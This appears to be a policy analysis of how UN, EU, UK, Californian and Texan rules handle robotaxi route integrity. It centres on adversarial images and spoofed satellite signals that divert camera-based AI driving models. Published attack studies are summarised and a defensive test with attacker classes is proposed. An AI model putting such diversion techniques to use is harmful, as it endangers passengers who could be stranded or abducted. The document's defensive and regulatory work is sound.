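In Europe and Britain, an authority has to approve a driverless vehicle before it goes into regular use, even if the developer has judged its own safety case adequate. A US manufacturer can certify its own vehicles. In December 2026, much of the European and British system was still unfinished. The UN regulation written for driverless vehicles hadn't taken effect, the EU allowed only small numbers of robotaxis, and Britain hadn't opened its authorisation scheme. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, had been in force since January 2021.

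### One set of UN rules under two agreements

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for ADS on 24 June 2026. It voted twice because its members belong to two treaties with different effects, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

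The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185, and sources differ on when it takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an estimate of about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation then enters into force unless more than a fifth of them have objected. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections. That is unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. The regulation should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, so no authority could grant an approval under it in December 2026.

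The version under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start that process for some or all of the text, and to give its reasons in writing if it can't. The United States could adopt the technical requirements and still let manufacturers certify their own cars. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years. China's delegate said her country's regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detail, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

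The forum also amended roughly 90 older regulations so they work for vehicles without driver controls. Countries that apply these regulations should therefore avoid a dispute like the one over the Cybercab's missing brake pedal.

### What a manufacturer has to prove

The UN rules require an ADS to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. The January draft used the phrase "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

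The manufacturer first sets up a safety management system and has it audited. This system consists of the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last vehicle is scrapped. The manufacturer then tests the automated driving system (ADS) in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and shows that its simulations are credible enough to count as evidence. It brings these results together in a safety case. After launch, it monitors its vehicles and reports on their performance, and each vehicle records safety-relevant data.

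*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The authority examines the evidence and can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on fixed tests with pass marks.

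This is a sensible choice for ordinary driving, because a manufacturer could tune its software to pass a fixed list of tests, and no list could cover every road. But the result then depends on which dangers the manufacturer thought to include. The authority runs its own confirmatory tests. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the scenarios for these tests depend on the ADS, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor may also consider the claims in the safety case and may test outside the operational design domain. An assessor could therefore put a deceptive image in front of the car, but has little reason to think of doing so when starting from a safety case that never mentions attackers.

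The draft guidance also suggests that assessors judge whether the tests cover enough by looking at the driving environment, the skills the car needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. A tester could cover all of these thoroughly without testing the car against an adversary. The guidance wasn't final in spring 2026 and can't create new duties, but authorities will probably rely on it when they apply such general rules.

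The UN rules mostly depend on older regulations to deal with deliberate interference. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells vehicle cybersecurity products, says that the rules treat cybersecurity as a responsibility throughout a vehicle's life, in line with Regulation 155 and its companion regulation on software updates. The drafting group listed remote assistance among the topics that the first version doesn't address. This is a serious gap, since remote staff are most likely to be able to help a rider whose vehicle has been diverted.

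A separate part of the rules covers how the ADS interacts with its users. Several late drafting proposals for this part dealt with a person who may have to take over, for example where that person should be looking. A robotaxi rider needs different information, above all where the car is going.

An ADS must have a strategy for responding to police officers and others who direct traffic. The examples in one British proposal for the guidance include instructions to pull over or avoid a particular road, which officers might give through written signs or messages on a vehicle's light bar. This complicates camera security, because a driverless car may sometimes have to change its route in response to a display on the vehicle ahead, which is also where the attacker in *Beyond Crash* puts the deceptive images. Under the proposal, manufacturers may pass such instructions to remote staff, who could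 check with the police before the car obeys. That would be safer but slower than letting the driving model decide.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology. That assessment seems right, particularly for deception.

### When an image counts as a cyber threat

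Regulation 155 requires two approvals. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a working cybersecurity management system. It then needs approval for each vehicle type, for which it must identify the vehicle's critical elements, assess the risks to them, put proportionate protections in place and test whether the protections work. It must keep monitoring for attacks afterwards. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024.

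An annex lists the threats that every risk assessment must consider, in seven groups:

- the company's servers
- the vehicle's communication channels
- software updates
- human mistakes that help an attacker
- external connections
- data and code stored in the vehicle
- other weaknesses in the design that an attacker could exploit

It is unclear whether the regulation covers an attack that puts a patterned display in front of a camera, since the attacker doesn't need to break into a computer. A hostile image fits the regulation's definition of a threat, "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. But the attack may not fit the definition of cybersecurity, which is protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", because the camera and computer work as their engineers intended.

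The threat list provides a better argument for including images. Its examples of false messages include spoofed satellite signals, which Zeng and colleagues used to mislead drivers. Like a deceptive image, a spoofed signal can divert a car without the attacker breaking into its systems. It would be odd to require manufacturers to consider spoofed signals but let them ignore deceptive images.

Another entry covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". Cameras are sensors, but the entry is probably about radio links, because it is under a heading about the vehicle's connectivity, next to remote keys and telematics.

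The annex's protections against these threats fit images poorly. To guard against false messages, the vehicle has to verify that a message is authentic and unaltered. This works for a software update, which carries a digital signature, but light from a road sign doesn't carry one. A manufacturer would need other defences, such as checking the car's turns against its planned route.

Even if the list doesn't cover hostile images, the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk". Published experiments on route hijacking make it hard to argue that such images are irrelevant to a car that depends on cameras, so the better reading is that the risk assessment should cover them.

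That reading may not change much in practice. A manufacturer that assessed the attack in *Beyond Crash* would rate it as difficult, because the attacker needs so much equipment and knowledge. If its engineers counted only crashes as harm, they would also rate the consequences as mild. The regulation requires little or no protection against the resulting low risk. The engineers would rate the consequences as more severe if they counted the abduction of a passenger as harm. The regulation allows this, since it refers to harm to individuals and doesn't limit that to injuries from collisions, but it leaves the ratings to the manufacturer and the authority that reviews them.

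### The EU's driverless rules and their limit on numbers

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed approval of driverless vehicles since 2022, so it is the most developed of these regimes. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, performance tests alone aren't enough for such complex systems. The manufacturer must also document that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users throughout its life.

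The regulation covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi service does; carrying them on a predefined route with a fixed start and end, as a driverless shuttle does; and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

It is relatively clear about passengers. They must get adequate information wherever they need it to travel safely, and they must be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop the vehicle. If remote staff are part of the safety concept, passengers must also be able to call them. These provisions would have helped several of the riders whose cars went the wrong way, such as Elliot Slade in the construction zone. But a stop button doesn't help a passenger who hasn't noticed the wrong turn, and the duty to inform passengers doesn't expressly require a display that compares the planned route with the actual one.

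The limit on numbers comes from the EU's scheme for vehicles built in small series. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) gives the limit as 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year across the EU. Zoox's American exemption allows 2,500 vehicles a year. A company that wanted a European fleet the size of Waymo's, with over 4,000 cars of a single type, would have to register them over three years. The limit restricts how many people one faulty or vulnerable design can affect while authorities gain experience, though it doesn't make any single car safer.

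The March 2026 amendment lifts the limit only for valet parking. The Commission chose this as the first step because carmakers already had systems ready for mass production. Cars also move slowly in car parks. The amendment sets a top speed of 30 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes hard after half a second stops in about nine metres. The amendment can therefore be stricter than the rules for road traffic and require the car to avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path. One test places the smallest person or object that the car must detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp.

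One of the parking tests is relevant to route integrity. The car has to travel from the hand-over point to "the intended parking space", so it fails if it parks anywhere else, even if it drives perfectly. This is simple to check in a garage, where there are few possible routes and the right space is known. The test doesn't involve an attacker, but it makes arriving at the right place part of what the approved system has to do.

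The other provision requires the manufacturer to ensure the "availability, compatibility and security" of any information the car relies on from outside the vehicle. The amendment's description of valet parking includes markers that help a car locate itself, and some of these could be wall patterns that the car reads with its cameras. If so, the manufacturer has to consider what happens when somebody covers or replaces one. No similar sentence covers road signs, probably because a manufacturer can make an agreement with a car park but can't secure every sign in a city.

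### The AI Act's clause on adversarial inputs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest legal wording on this kind of attack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers need measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples. This wording covers adversarial patches, even though the attacker doesn't break into a computer.

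But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act treats products that already have their own approval systems, including motor vehicles, separately. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts future detailed rules on AI that serves as a safety component in vehicles. Manufacturers can't breach this duty because it applies to the Commission.

One reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a carmaker already has to satisfy an approval authority that understands brakes, crashes and traffic, and a second set of assessments could produce contradictory demands. The arrangement also causes delay. The Commission adopted the March 2026 amendment under the power to which this duty applies, but the amendment's recitals don't mention the AI Act, and its new technical requirements are about parking. The duty to take the AI Act's requirements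 "into account" is also weaker than a duty to copy them. The Commission could consider Article 15 and conclude that Regulation 155 is sufficient, which would leave open whether that regulation covers images.

Requiring the manufacturer to submit a threat model for deceptive images, and the results of tests based on it, would settle the matter for cars approved in the EU. This would need a short addition to the driverless rules.

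### Britain's safety test and its licensed operators

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test before the government authorises it. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. It travels safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

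The Act doesn't define "acceptably safe", but the government must publish a statement of safety principles and use it when applying the test. These principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer British roads. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, so Waymo's favourable comparison with average human drivers wouldn't by itself show that its vehicles meet the British test.

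The Act divides responsibility between two roles. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to meet its obligations. If the vehicle travels without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. One company can fill both roles. The government can issue compliance notices, impose fines and order redress.

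The operator has general responsibility for detecting problems during a journey and responding to them. This duty applies even without a crash or a vehicle fault. A car that stops in a live lane has a problem, and on any ordinary reading so does a car that is taking its passenger to the wrong place. Of the duties in these regimes, this one comes closest to protecting route integrity.

How well it protects riders will depend on the detailed regulations, which could require operators to compare each car's position with its booked route, or only to answer calls from passengers. The Department for Transport announced in 2025 that the full scheme is due to start in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can use the Act's separate permits for passenger services.

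### A diversion without a crash

Suppose a robotaxi is taking a woman to a hotel in a city she doesn't know. It should turn left at the next junction, but a display on the vehicle ahead makes the driving model go straight on, and the same thing happens at the next two junctions. The car obeys every traffic rule, hits nothing and stops on a quiet street about 200 metres from the hotel. She gets out, realises the mistake and complains through the app. The table assumes that each regime is fully in operation and applies to this car.

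| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Duty most likely to apply | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected to take effect in January 2027 | Drive as safely as a competent human | The manufacturer, if the event meets a reporting threshold |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Assess and manage the risk of such an attack | The manufacturer, at least once a year, if it recognises an attack |
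| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with a limit on numbers | Stay within the approved area or route | The manufacturer, if the car left that area or the cause was a security problem |
| EU AI Act | In force, but not directly for vehicles | None for the manufacturer | Nobody |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation and licensing not yet open | Detect and respond to problems during the journey | Depends on future regulations |

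The missed turns were failures of the driving task under the EU's amended definitions, which include "executing the manoeuvre" among the functions of driving. The European Commission wrote these definitions partly to match the UN's. A manufacturer could still argue that a wrong destination is a navigation problem outside the approval authority's remit, because the UN rules cover the driving task and AUTOCRYPT says that choosing a destination and planning the route fall outside it. In this example, however, the navigation system correctly instructed the car to turn left, and the driving model didn't do so.

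A stronger reply for the manufacturer is that the requirement is about safety, and going straight on was safe. A careful human driver who misses a turn also carries on to the next junction rather than swerving. But a careful human wouldn't miss three turns in a row because of patterns on the back of a van. An authority that took the comparison with a competent driver seriously could treat those misses as evidence that the car's perception is unreliable, and that the next image might send it into oncoming traffic. It would still struggle to prove a breach from one harmless trip. A proposal for the draft guidance on reporting would count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one, and a single diversion without injury would rate low on both.

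The EU rules treat a vehicle that goes the wrong way differently depending on the type of service, although the harm to the passenger is the same. If the vehicle were a shuttle approved for one predefined route, the first missed turn would take it outside its operational design domain. It would have to recognise this and stop safely, and the manufacturer would have to report it. A robotaxi approved for the whole city centre can go the wrong way three times without leaving its permitted area.

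Under Regulation 155, the attack's success wouldn't by itself prove a breach, since no manufacturer can prevent every attack. The manufacturer would be in breach if its risk assessment had ignored hostile images without a good reason. If it had considered them and reasonably judged the risk to be low, it would have complied, but would now have to update the assessment.

In Britain, the operator would probably be in the weakest position. Its systems had both the booked route and the car's actual position, and the difference grew over three junctions. If nobody noticed until the passenger complained, the operator would have to explain why its monitoring was adequate. It might reply that robotaxis often leave the planned route because of traffic or roadworks, and that an alarm each time would overwhelm its staff. This is a fair point about small detours, but much less persuasive when the car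 ends the trip at an address nobody requested.

In all these regimes, someone has to recognise the event before anyone can report it, and automatic recording may not help. Two industry groups noted in a paper on heavy vehicles that the UN rules base some reporting thresholds on the triggers of event data recorders, which save data around a crash. A smooth drive to the wrong street wouldn't trigger a recorder, and rerouting could hide the diversion in the navigation log.

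The first evidence would probably be the complaint, which would go to the company that runs the app. Most of the reporting duties fall on the manufacturer, which may be a different company. The EU's March amendment partly closes this gap by obliging the manufacturer to extend its safety management system, through contracts or similar arrangements, to organisations that help to operate the vehicles. Such a contract could require the operator to report every unexplained arrival at a wrong address to the manufacturer, with the camera footage. Otherwise, customer service may refund the fare, record a routing error and delete the footage before anyone looks at the van ahead.

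## Permits to carry passengers without a driver

Approving a car is a separate decision from approving the taxi service that uses it. A car may drive well while its operator has no plan for a rider who falls ill, can't find the right vehicle or wants to get out. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (the Commission) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it.

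### Two agencies and four programmes

A manufacturer applies to the DMV first. It has to state its operational design domain and satisfy the DMV that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. To carry passengers, it then needs a charter-party carrier permit from the Commission and a place in one of four programmes. Two are pilots and two are deployment programmes, and the company can charge fares only in the deployment programmes. Each kind has one version with a safety driver and one without.

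Cruise became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in June 2022, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo went through all four programmes between July 2019 and August 2023 and now appears to be the only company charging for driverless rides in the state.

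Zoox has a pilot permit. Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* reports that Nuro, which is preparing a service with Uber, says it is one of five companies with both a DMV permit for driverless testing and a Commission permit for pilot rides with a safety driver. Those two permits together don't allow a company to carry the public without a driver. Tesla's Bay Area service, which still has safety monitors, is outside these programmes. Pat Tsen of the Commission explains in The Rideshare Guy's podcast *The Driverless Digest* why it doesn't count as an autonomous vehicle service under the Commission's rules.

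### What a passenger safety plan must cover

A company that wants to charge for driverless rides has to file a passenger safety plan. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the letter approving Waymo's latest plan, sets out the minimum contents. The company must describe how it will:

- minimise the risks of riding without a driver, including assault and harassment if strangers share rides
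- respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, such as hostile people
- teach passengers about the technology and the safety procedures
- make sure that they can safely identify, enter and leave the car they booked
- let them contact staff during the ride and get a timely and complete response
- collect, answer and keep their comments and complaints
- make all of this work for passengers with disabilities

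The list covers most of the harms that robotaxi riders have reported, but it doesn't mention the route or the destination. The first item could include diversion, since leaving someone on an unfamiliar street at night is a safety risk. But a company that interprets that item as covering only crashes and assaults can file a complete plan that doesn't address diversion.

### What Waymo's plan offers a rider

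Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains the plan the Commission approved. The screen in the car shows the destination and the estimated time of arrival. If a display on another vehicle diverted the car, the destination shown would presumably stay correct, and the arrival time might slip by a minute or two, as it does in traffic.

Riders can end a trip early with a "Pull over" button on the screen or in the app. The car confirms the request and looks for a safe place to stop. Riders can also reach support staff at any hour by phone, chat or email, or through the car's speakers. Staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds, but a car at 25 mph covers about 670 metres in that time, more than three times the length of the longest diversions in *Beyond Crash*. The button is therefore the better protection, provided the rider has noticed that something is wrong.

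Under the plan, Waymo's staff also initiate contact with riders when the car's diagnostics show a need, such as an unfastened seat belt. If the software detects a collision or another interruption, it alerts staff immediately, and they check on the riders and call 911 if necessary. The plan's sections on rider support and adverse events don't mention comparing the car's actual route with the planned one or telling riders when their route changes. Waymo may do more than the plan describes, since the agent who spoke to Mike Johns in his circling car had received notice of a routing problem. But the Commission would struggle to enforce a practice that isn't in the plan.

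The plan covers threats from strangers in more detail. Riders who feel threatened can sound the horn or tell staff they urgently need help. Staff can play messages through the outside speakers, including a warning that the authorities are on their way. The plan does not commit staff to moving the car away from an attacker, which Doug Fulop wanted when a man attacked his Waymo. If a rider appears to be committing a crime, staff end the trip at a safe place and call 911.

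One provision comes close to addressing camera security. If the car detects that somebody has manipulated its external sensors, it stops safely and alerts staff. This should help when someone covers a camera, but probably not against a pattern on the back of a van, because nobody has touched the sensors.

Blind riders would find a diversion especially hard to notice because they can't see the street or a map. Waymo offers them extra audio during the ride, for example to explain why the car is giving way. The same feature could announce a change of route at little extra cost.

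### How the Commission reviews a plan

Waymo needed a new approval because the DMV had extended the company's operating area in November 2025 and accepted a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo filed the updated plan on 28 January 2026, and Commission staff approved it on 14 August. The decision opened 18 counties to the service and allowed Waymo to more than triple its area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026).

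Anyone can protest against such a filing, but only on narrow grounds. San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say. Staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that local control was a policy question for another proceeding. They reviewed only whether the plan met the existing requirements, and found it "complete".

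San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, criticized this test when the Commission was considering Waymo's first application. It objected that the draft approval set no conditions and rested on a plan that was complete and seemed reasonable. The criticism is largely right, because a company passes by describing its procedures, and the approval letter doesn't mention any test of whether they work. Staff could test some of those procedures by riding in ten cars and pressing the support button each time.

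In May 2026, however, the staff asked Waymo for more detail on children travelling alone and on the safety of riders when the service breaks down. The first question followed a March complaint by the California Gig Workers Union, described in SEIU 1021's *California Gig Workers Union files complaint against Waymo*, that Waymo was knowingly carrying unaccompanied minors. Waymo requires account holders in California to be at least 18, and told the Commission how it detects and deals with younger riders. So staff can raise a subject without waiting for a new rule, and they could have asked about unexplained changes of route in the same letter.

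The courts have given the Commission broad discretion over permits. In a challenge to Waymo's permit, a court accepted that the company had a "good safety record" and that isolated traffic violations did not undermine the approval. According to Perkins Coie's *CPUC did not abuse its discretion issuing driverless AV deployment permit*, the Commission refuses or revokes a permit only for "repeated or egregious violations".

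### What happens after approval

Companies in the deployment programmes send the Commission quarterly data, including miles travelled and where trips begin and end, according to All Global News' *Robotaxi companies get the green light to charge for rides in California*. The trip data are aggregated and anonymous. They may show that a car dropped someone in a certain district, but they would reveal a wrong destination only if they also included the one the rider had booked. New rules also require reports of stoppages, but a car that drives smoothly to the wrong place probably won't generate one.

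The DMV has stronger powers to stop bad driving, and it gained more in 2026. According to Ensonhaber's *Yeni düzenleme kabul edildi*, rules in force since July let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can restrict or revoke a permit if the company doesn't fix the problem.

Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV imposed the November freeway ban by adding a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. The agency cited the construction-zone incursions and a car that had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

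The ban also revived the demand for local control. San Diego transport officials repeated that demand in November, after the ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

The Commission's own rules may change too. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, had no legal effect until the commissioners voted on it, in October at the earliest. It would let pilot companies serve airports without a driver. It would also disclose more operating areas to the public, though Tesla objected that these contain trade secrets. A company that loses its DMV permit already loses its passenger authorisation automatically. Under the proposal, it would have to show the Commission's staff that it had resolved the cause before they restored the authorisation. A later decision would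 set the rules on unaccompanied minors.

The airport proposal would require companies to add the particular risks of airport trips to their safety plans, and would give those already serving airports 30 days to do it. This is a useful precedent for route integrity, because the Commission could also require the plans to cover unexplained changes of route.

### What the law asks of remote staff

Much of the recent law on remote staff concerns the police and fire services. California's 2026 rules require companies to set up ways to communicate with emergency crews and to clear their cars from an emergency area within two minutes. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that another new rule penalises a company whose car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes.

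The protection for riders is less specific. The Commission requires a timely and complete response when riders contact the company, but lets the company define "timely". DMV regulations from 2018 also require a communication link that gives remote operators the vehicle's location and status and lets them talk to passengers if a failure puts anyone in danger. A car on the wrong street has arguably failed, but if its diagnostics report no fault, the remote operator gets no prompt to talk to the passengers.

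Waymo's plan divides the work among several teams. Remote assistants give the car information and suggestions, rider support talks to passengers, and an event response team handles disruptions. In rare cases, event response agents can move the car themselves at very low speed over a very short distance, for example to get a stuck car from a freeway lane to the shoulder. They can also authorise the police to drive it manually. The list of required contents for a safety plan doesn't mention the risk that someone misuses these powers.

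### Britain's permits and the Texas authorisation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate permit for automated passenger services. The permit can cover a service that works like a taxi or a bus, and exempts it from taxi, private hire and bus laws. Local authorities have much more power than in California, because a taxi-like service needs the consent of the authority that licenses taxis in the area. The government must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially.

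Under the Act, each permit must require its holder to publish reports on the service, including the steps it takes to safeguard passengers and to meet the needs of older and disabled people. The Act doesn't prescribe a safety plan like California's. Other conditions can differ between permits, so an official worried about diversion could require one permit holder to monitor routes without changing the law for everyone.

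Texas requires much less than California. Under a 2025 law, a company needs authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before it runs driverless vehicles commercially. The company must declare, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and can reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. It must also give first responders a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The authorisation doesn't require a passenger safety plan, so it has no equivalent of California's rules on contacting staff or keeping complaints.

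None of these regimes expressly requires an operator to detect an unexplained change of route, tell the rider about it, record it or report it. The table lists the closest duty in each regime.

| | Detect it | Tell the rider | Record it | Report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote link showing the car's location | Respond when the rider makes contact | Keep complaints | Stoppages and trip data |
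| British permit | Possible permit condition | Possible permit condition | Possible permit condition | Published reports on safeguarding passengers |
| Texas authorisation | None | None | Recording device in the vehicle | None |

Britain's licensed operators will have a general duty to detect and respond to problems during a journey, which is stronger than anything in the table, but the licensing scheme hasn't opened yet.

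California requires carriers to keep complaints, and the Commission could use them to count trips that ended at the wrong destination. Waymo records every contact with rider support and sorts these records by subject. State law allows the Commission to inspect a carrier's records, so its staff could ask for every complaint about a wrong destination and compare each one with the car's position log and camera footage. They would miss cases where riders didn't notice or didn't complain, but this would be the first independent count of such cases, and it wouldn't need a new rule.

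### Should the law treat robotaxis as a passenger service?

Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), argue that lawyers have concentrated on crashes and liability and neglected the service itself. They welcome robotaxis, partly because fleets are easier to regulate than millions of private drivers. A few companies can follow complicated rules, and voters will object less to a charge on a fleet than to one on their own cars. But the opportunity to regulate robotaxis may be brief, as it was with Uber, which grew so fast that many cities lost the chance to enforce their rules against it.

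Smith and Wansley's main worry is monopoly. A large fleet can spread its costs and offer shorter waits, so one or two companies may come to dominate a city. Uber and Lyft already do, but they can't raise fares too far because people can drive or take a bus instead. If robotaxis replace those alternatives, that limit on fares disappears. Smith and Wansley want regulators to act before that happens by keeping the market open to new companies, banning contracts that lock customers in, and giving riders access to competing networks in one place. In case competition fails, they also propose transparent fares that don't depend on who the rider is, and a duty to keep enough vehicles for emergencies.

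The best reply is that regulation is already a burden, while the monopoly doesn't exist yet. Smith and Wansley's own account of Uber and Lyft implies that robotaxi companies face the same restraint today. Permits can also protect the leader, since Waymo needed four years to get through California's programmes and a newcomer has to start while Waymo is already expanding. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a free-market commentary, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow and bureaucratic.

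Delay may also lead to more injuries. Waymo reports that its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If that holds in new areas, a slow review would lead to about 31 more injury crashes for every 10 million miles it leaves to human drivers. The 2026 review probably had a modest effect, because Waymo planned to expand gradually anyway, but a state that delayed several companies for years could do serious harm.

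This is a good argument against fixing fares or fleet sizes now, and against reviews that take months to confirm that a document is complete. It is a much weaker argument against basic duties to the rider. Nobody publishes how often each company goes to the wrong address, so passengers can't compare companies on it, and competition gives the companies little reason to improve. The operator already has the booked destination and the car's position, and a requirement to compare them wouldn't keep a new company out of the market. Smith and Wansley's main proposals for riders don't include such a duty, but it follows from their view that carrying people is a service with obligations of its own.

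## What a test of route integrity would have to contain

A legal duty to compare a car's position with its booked route would be hard to enforce without a test of whether the comparison works. No published test appears to check this for a driverless car under attack. The closest tests check whether a driving model follows navigation instructions when nobody is interfering with what its cameras see.

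### The nearest existing tests

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop test of 210 routes in the CARLA simulator. The test removes all other traffic and keeps every light green, so that a car has no good reason to ignore an instruction, and measures the share of instructions the car carries out. SimLingo, one of the two models that JackZebra diverted, completed none of the lane changes requested in words, although its success rate in an open-loop test was 83 percent. Xie and colleagues also wrote 15 routes in which the attacker gives the car malicious instructions without changing the scene, whereas JackZebra changes only the scene.

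*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* uses a yes-or-no measure of whether the last point of the planned path lies in a lane on the commanded route. The researchers took 14,918 junction scenes and added a command for every direction each junction allowed. A leading planner did not follow more than 30 percent of the commands that differed from what the recorded driver had done. The measure is clear, but it covers a plan of about four seconds and can't show where a car ends up.

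Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a run ends when the car strays more than 30 metres from its assigned route. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts such deviations separately from collisions and from the share of the route completed. It treats high rates of route deviation and of driving off the road as signs of hijacking, but a smooth diversion would raise only the rate of route deviation.

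None of these measures tests whether the car recognises its own mistake, or involves a passenger, and a full test needs to do both. The distances, numbers of trials and attacker classes below are suggestions, since no standard or study sets them.

### What counts as a pass

A car should pass a trial if it keeps to a route its planner authorised, or if it recognises that it has left the route and responds within set distances. Reasonable limits would be 50 metres for recognising the error and 100 metres for responding. At 25 mph, a car covers 100 metres in about nine seconds. Much looser limits would be of little use against JackZebra, whose longest diversions were only about 200 metres.

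The test should define the route as a sequence of streets. CARLA's 30-metre limit works well when the wrong street leaves the junction at a right angle, because the car crosses the limit after 30 metres. At a fork where the two roads separate by 20 degrees, the car would drive about 88 metres before it was 30 metres from the correct road. Checking which street the car is on avoids this delay, provided the position is accurate enough to tell the streets apart. The check also lets the car change lanes freely.

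To respond, the car would have to tell the rider, alert remote staff, and either return to an authorised route or end the trip somewhere safe. It would fail if it computed a new route without telling anyone, even if it later reached the right address. It would also fail if it ran a red light to stay on the route.

### How replanning hides a diversion

Suppose the planner tells the car to turn left, but a display on the vehicle ahead makes the car go straight. The navigation software computes a new route from the car's current position, perhaps with a left turn at the next junction, and the car is on its route again. If this happens three times, the log contains four routes, and the car appears to have followed each one until it missed a turn. A monitor that compares the car's position only with the newest route may never detect a problem.

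A change of route should count as authorised only if the planner issues it before the car reaches the junction concerned and records a reason other than the car's being off course, such as a closed road, heavy traffic, a request from the rider or an instruction from the police. The car could still follow a new route computed after a missed turn, but the monitor would record an unplanned deviation and add it to a count for the trip.

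An attacker would find it hard to keep this count low, because each time the car plans a new route, the attacker has to divert it again. Innocent mistakes should seldom repeat. If a car misses one turn in 2,000 and its errors are independent, a trip with 20 junctions has about a 1 percent chance of at least one missed turn, a 1 in 21,000 chance of at least two, and a 1 in 7 million chance of at least three. However, a closed road that is missing from the map could cause several deviations in a row without any attack.

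### Which attackers to include

*Beyond Crash* tested attackers with and without an exact copy of the driving model, and assumed that neither kind could see the victim's planned route. A broader test would also include attackers who know the destination and attackers who can interfere with the monitor.

| Attacker | Resources | Reason to include |
|---|---|---|
| None | A blank or harmless picture on the vehicle ahead | Shows how often the car goes wrong by itself |
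| Fixed image | A patch computed on a public model | Needs the least equipment |
| Adaptive display, similar model | A lead vehicle, but no copy of the car's own model | Probably the most an outsider would have |
| Adaptive display, exact model | A copy of the model, plus knowledge of the route and the monitor | Worst case for the cameras |
| False satellite signals | A transmitter, with or without the display | Attacks the position that the monitor relies on |
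| Misused access | Control of the operator's routing tools | Produces a route that is authorised but wrong |

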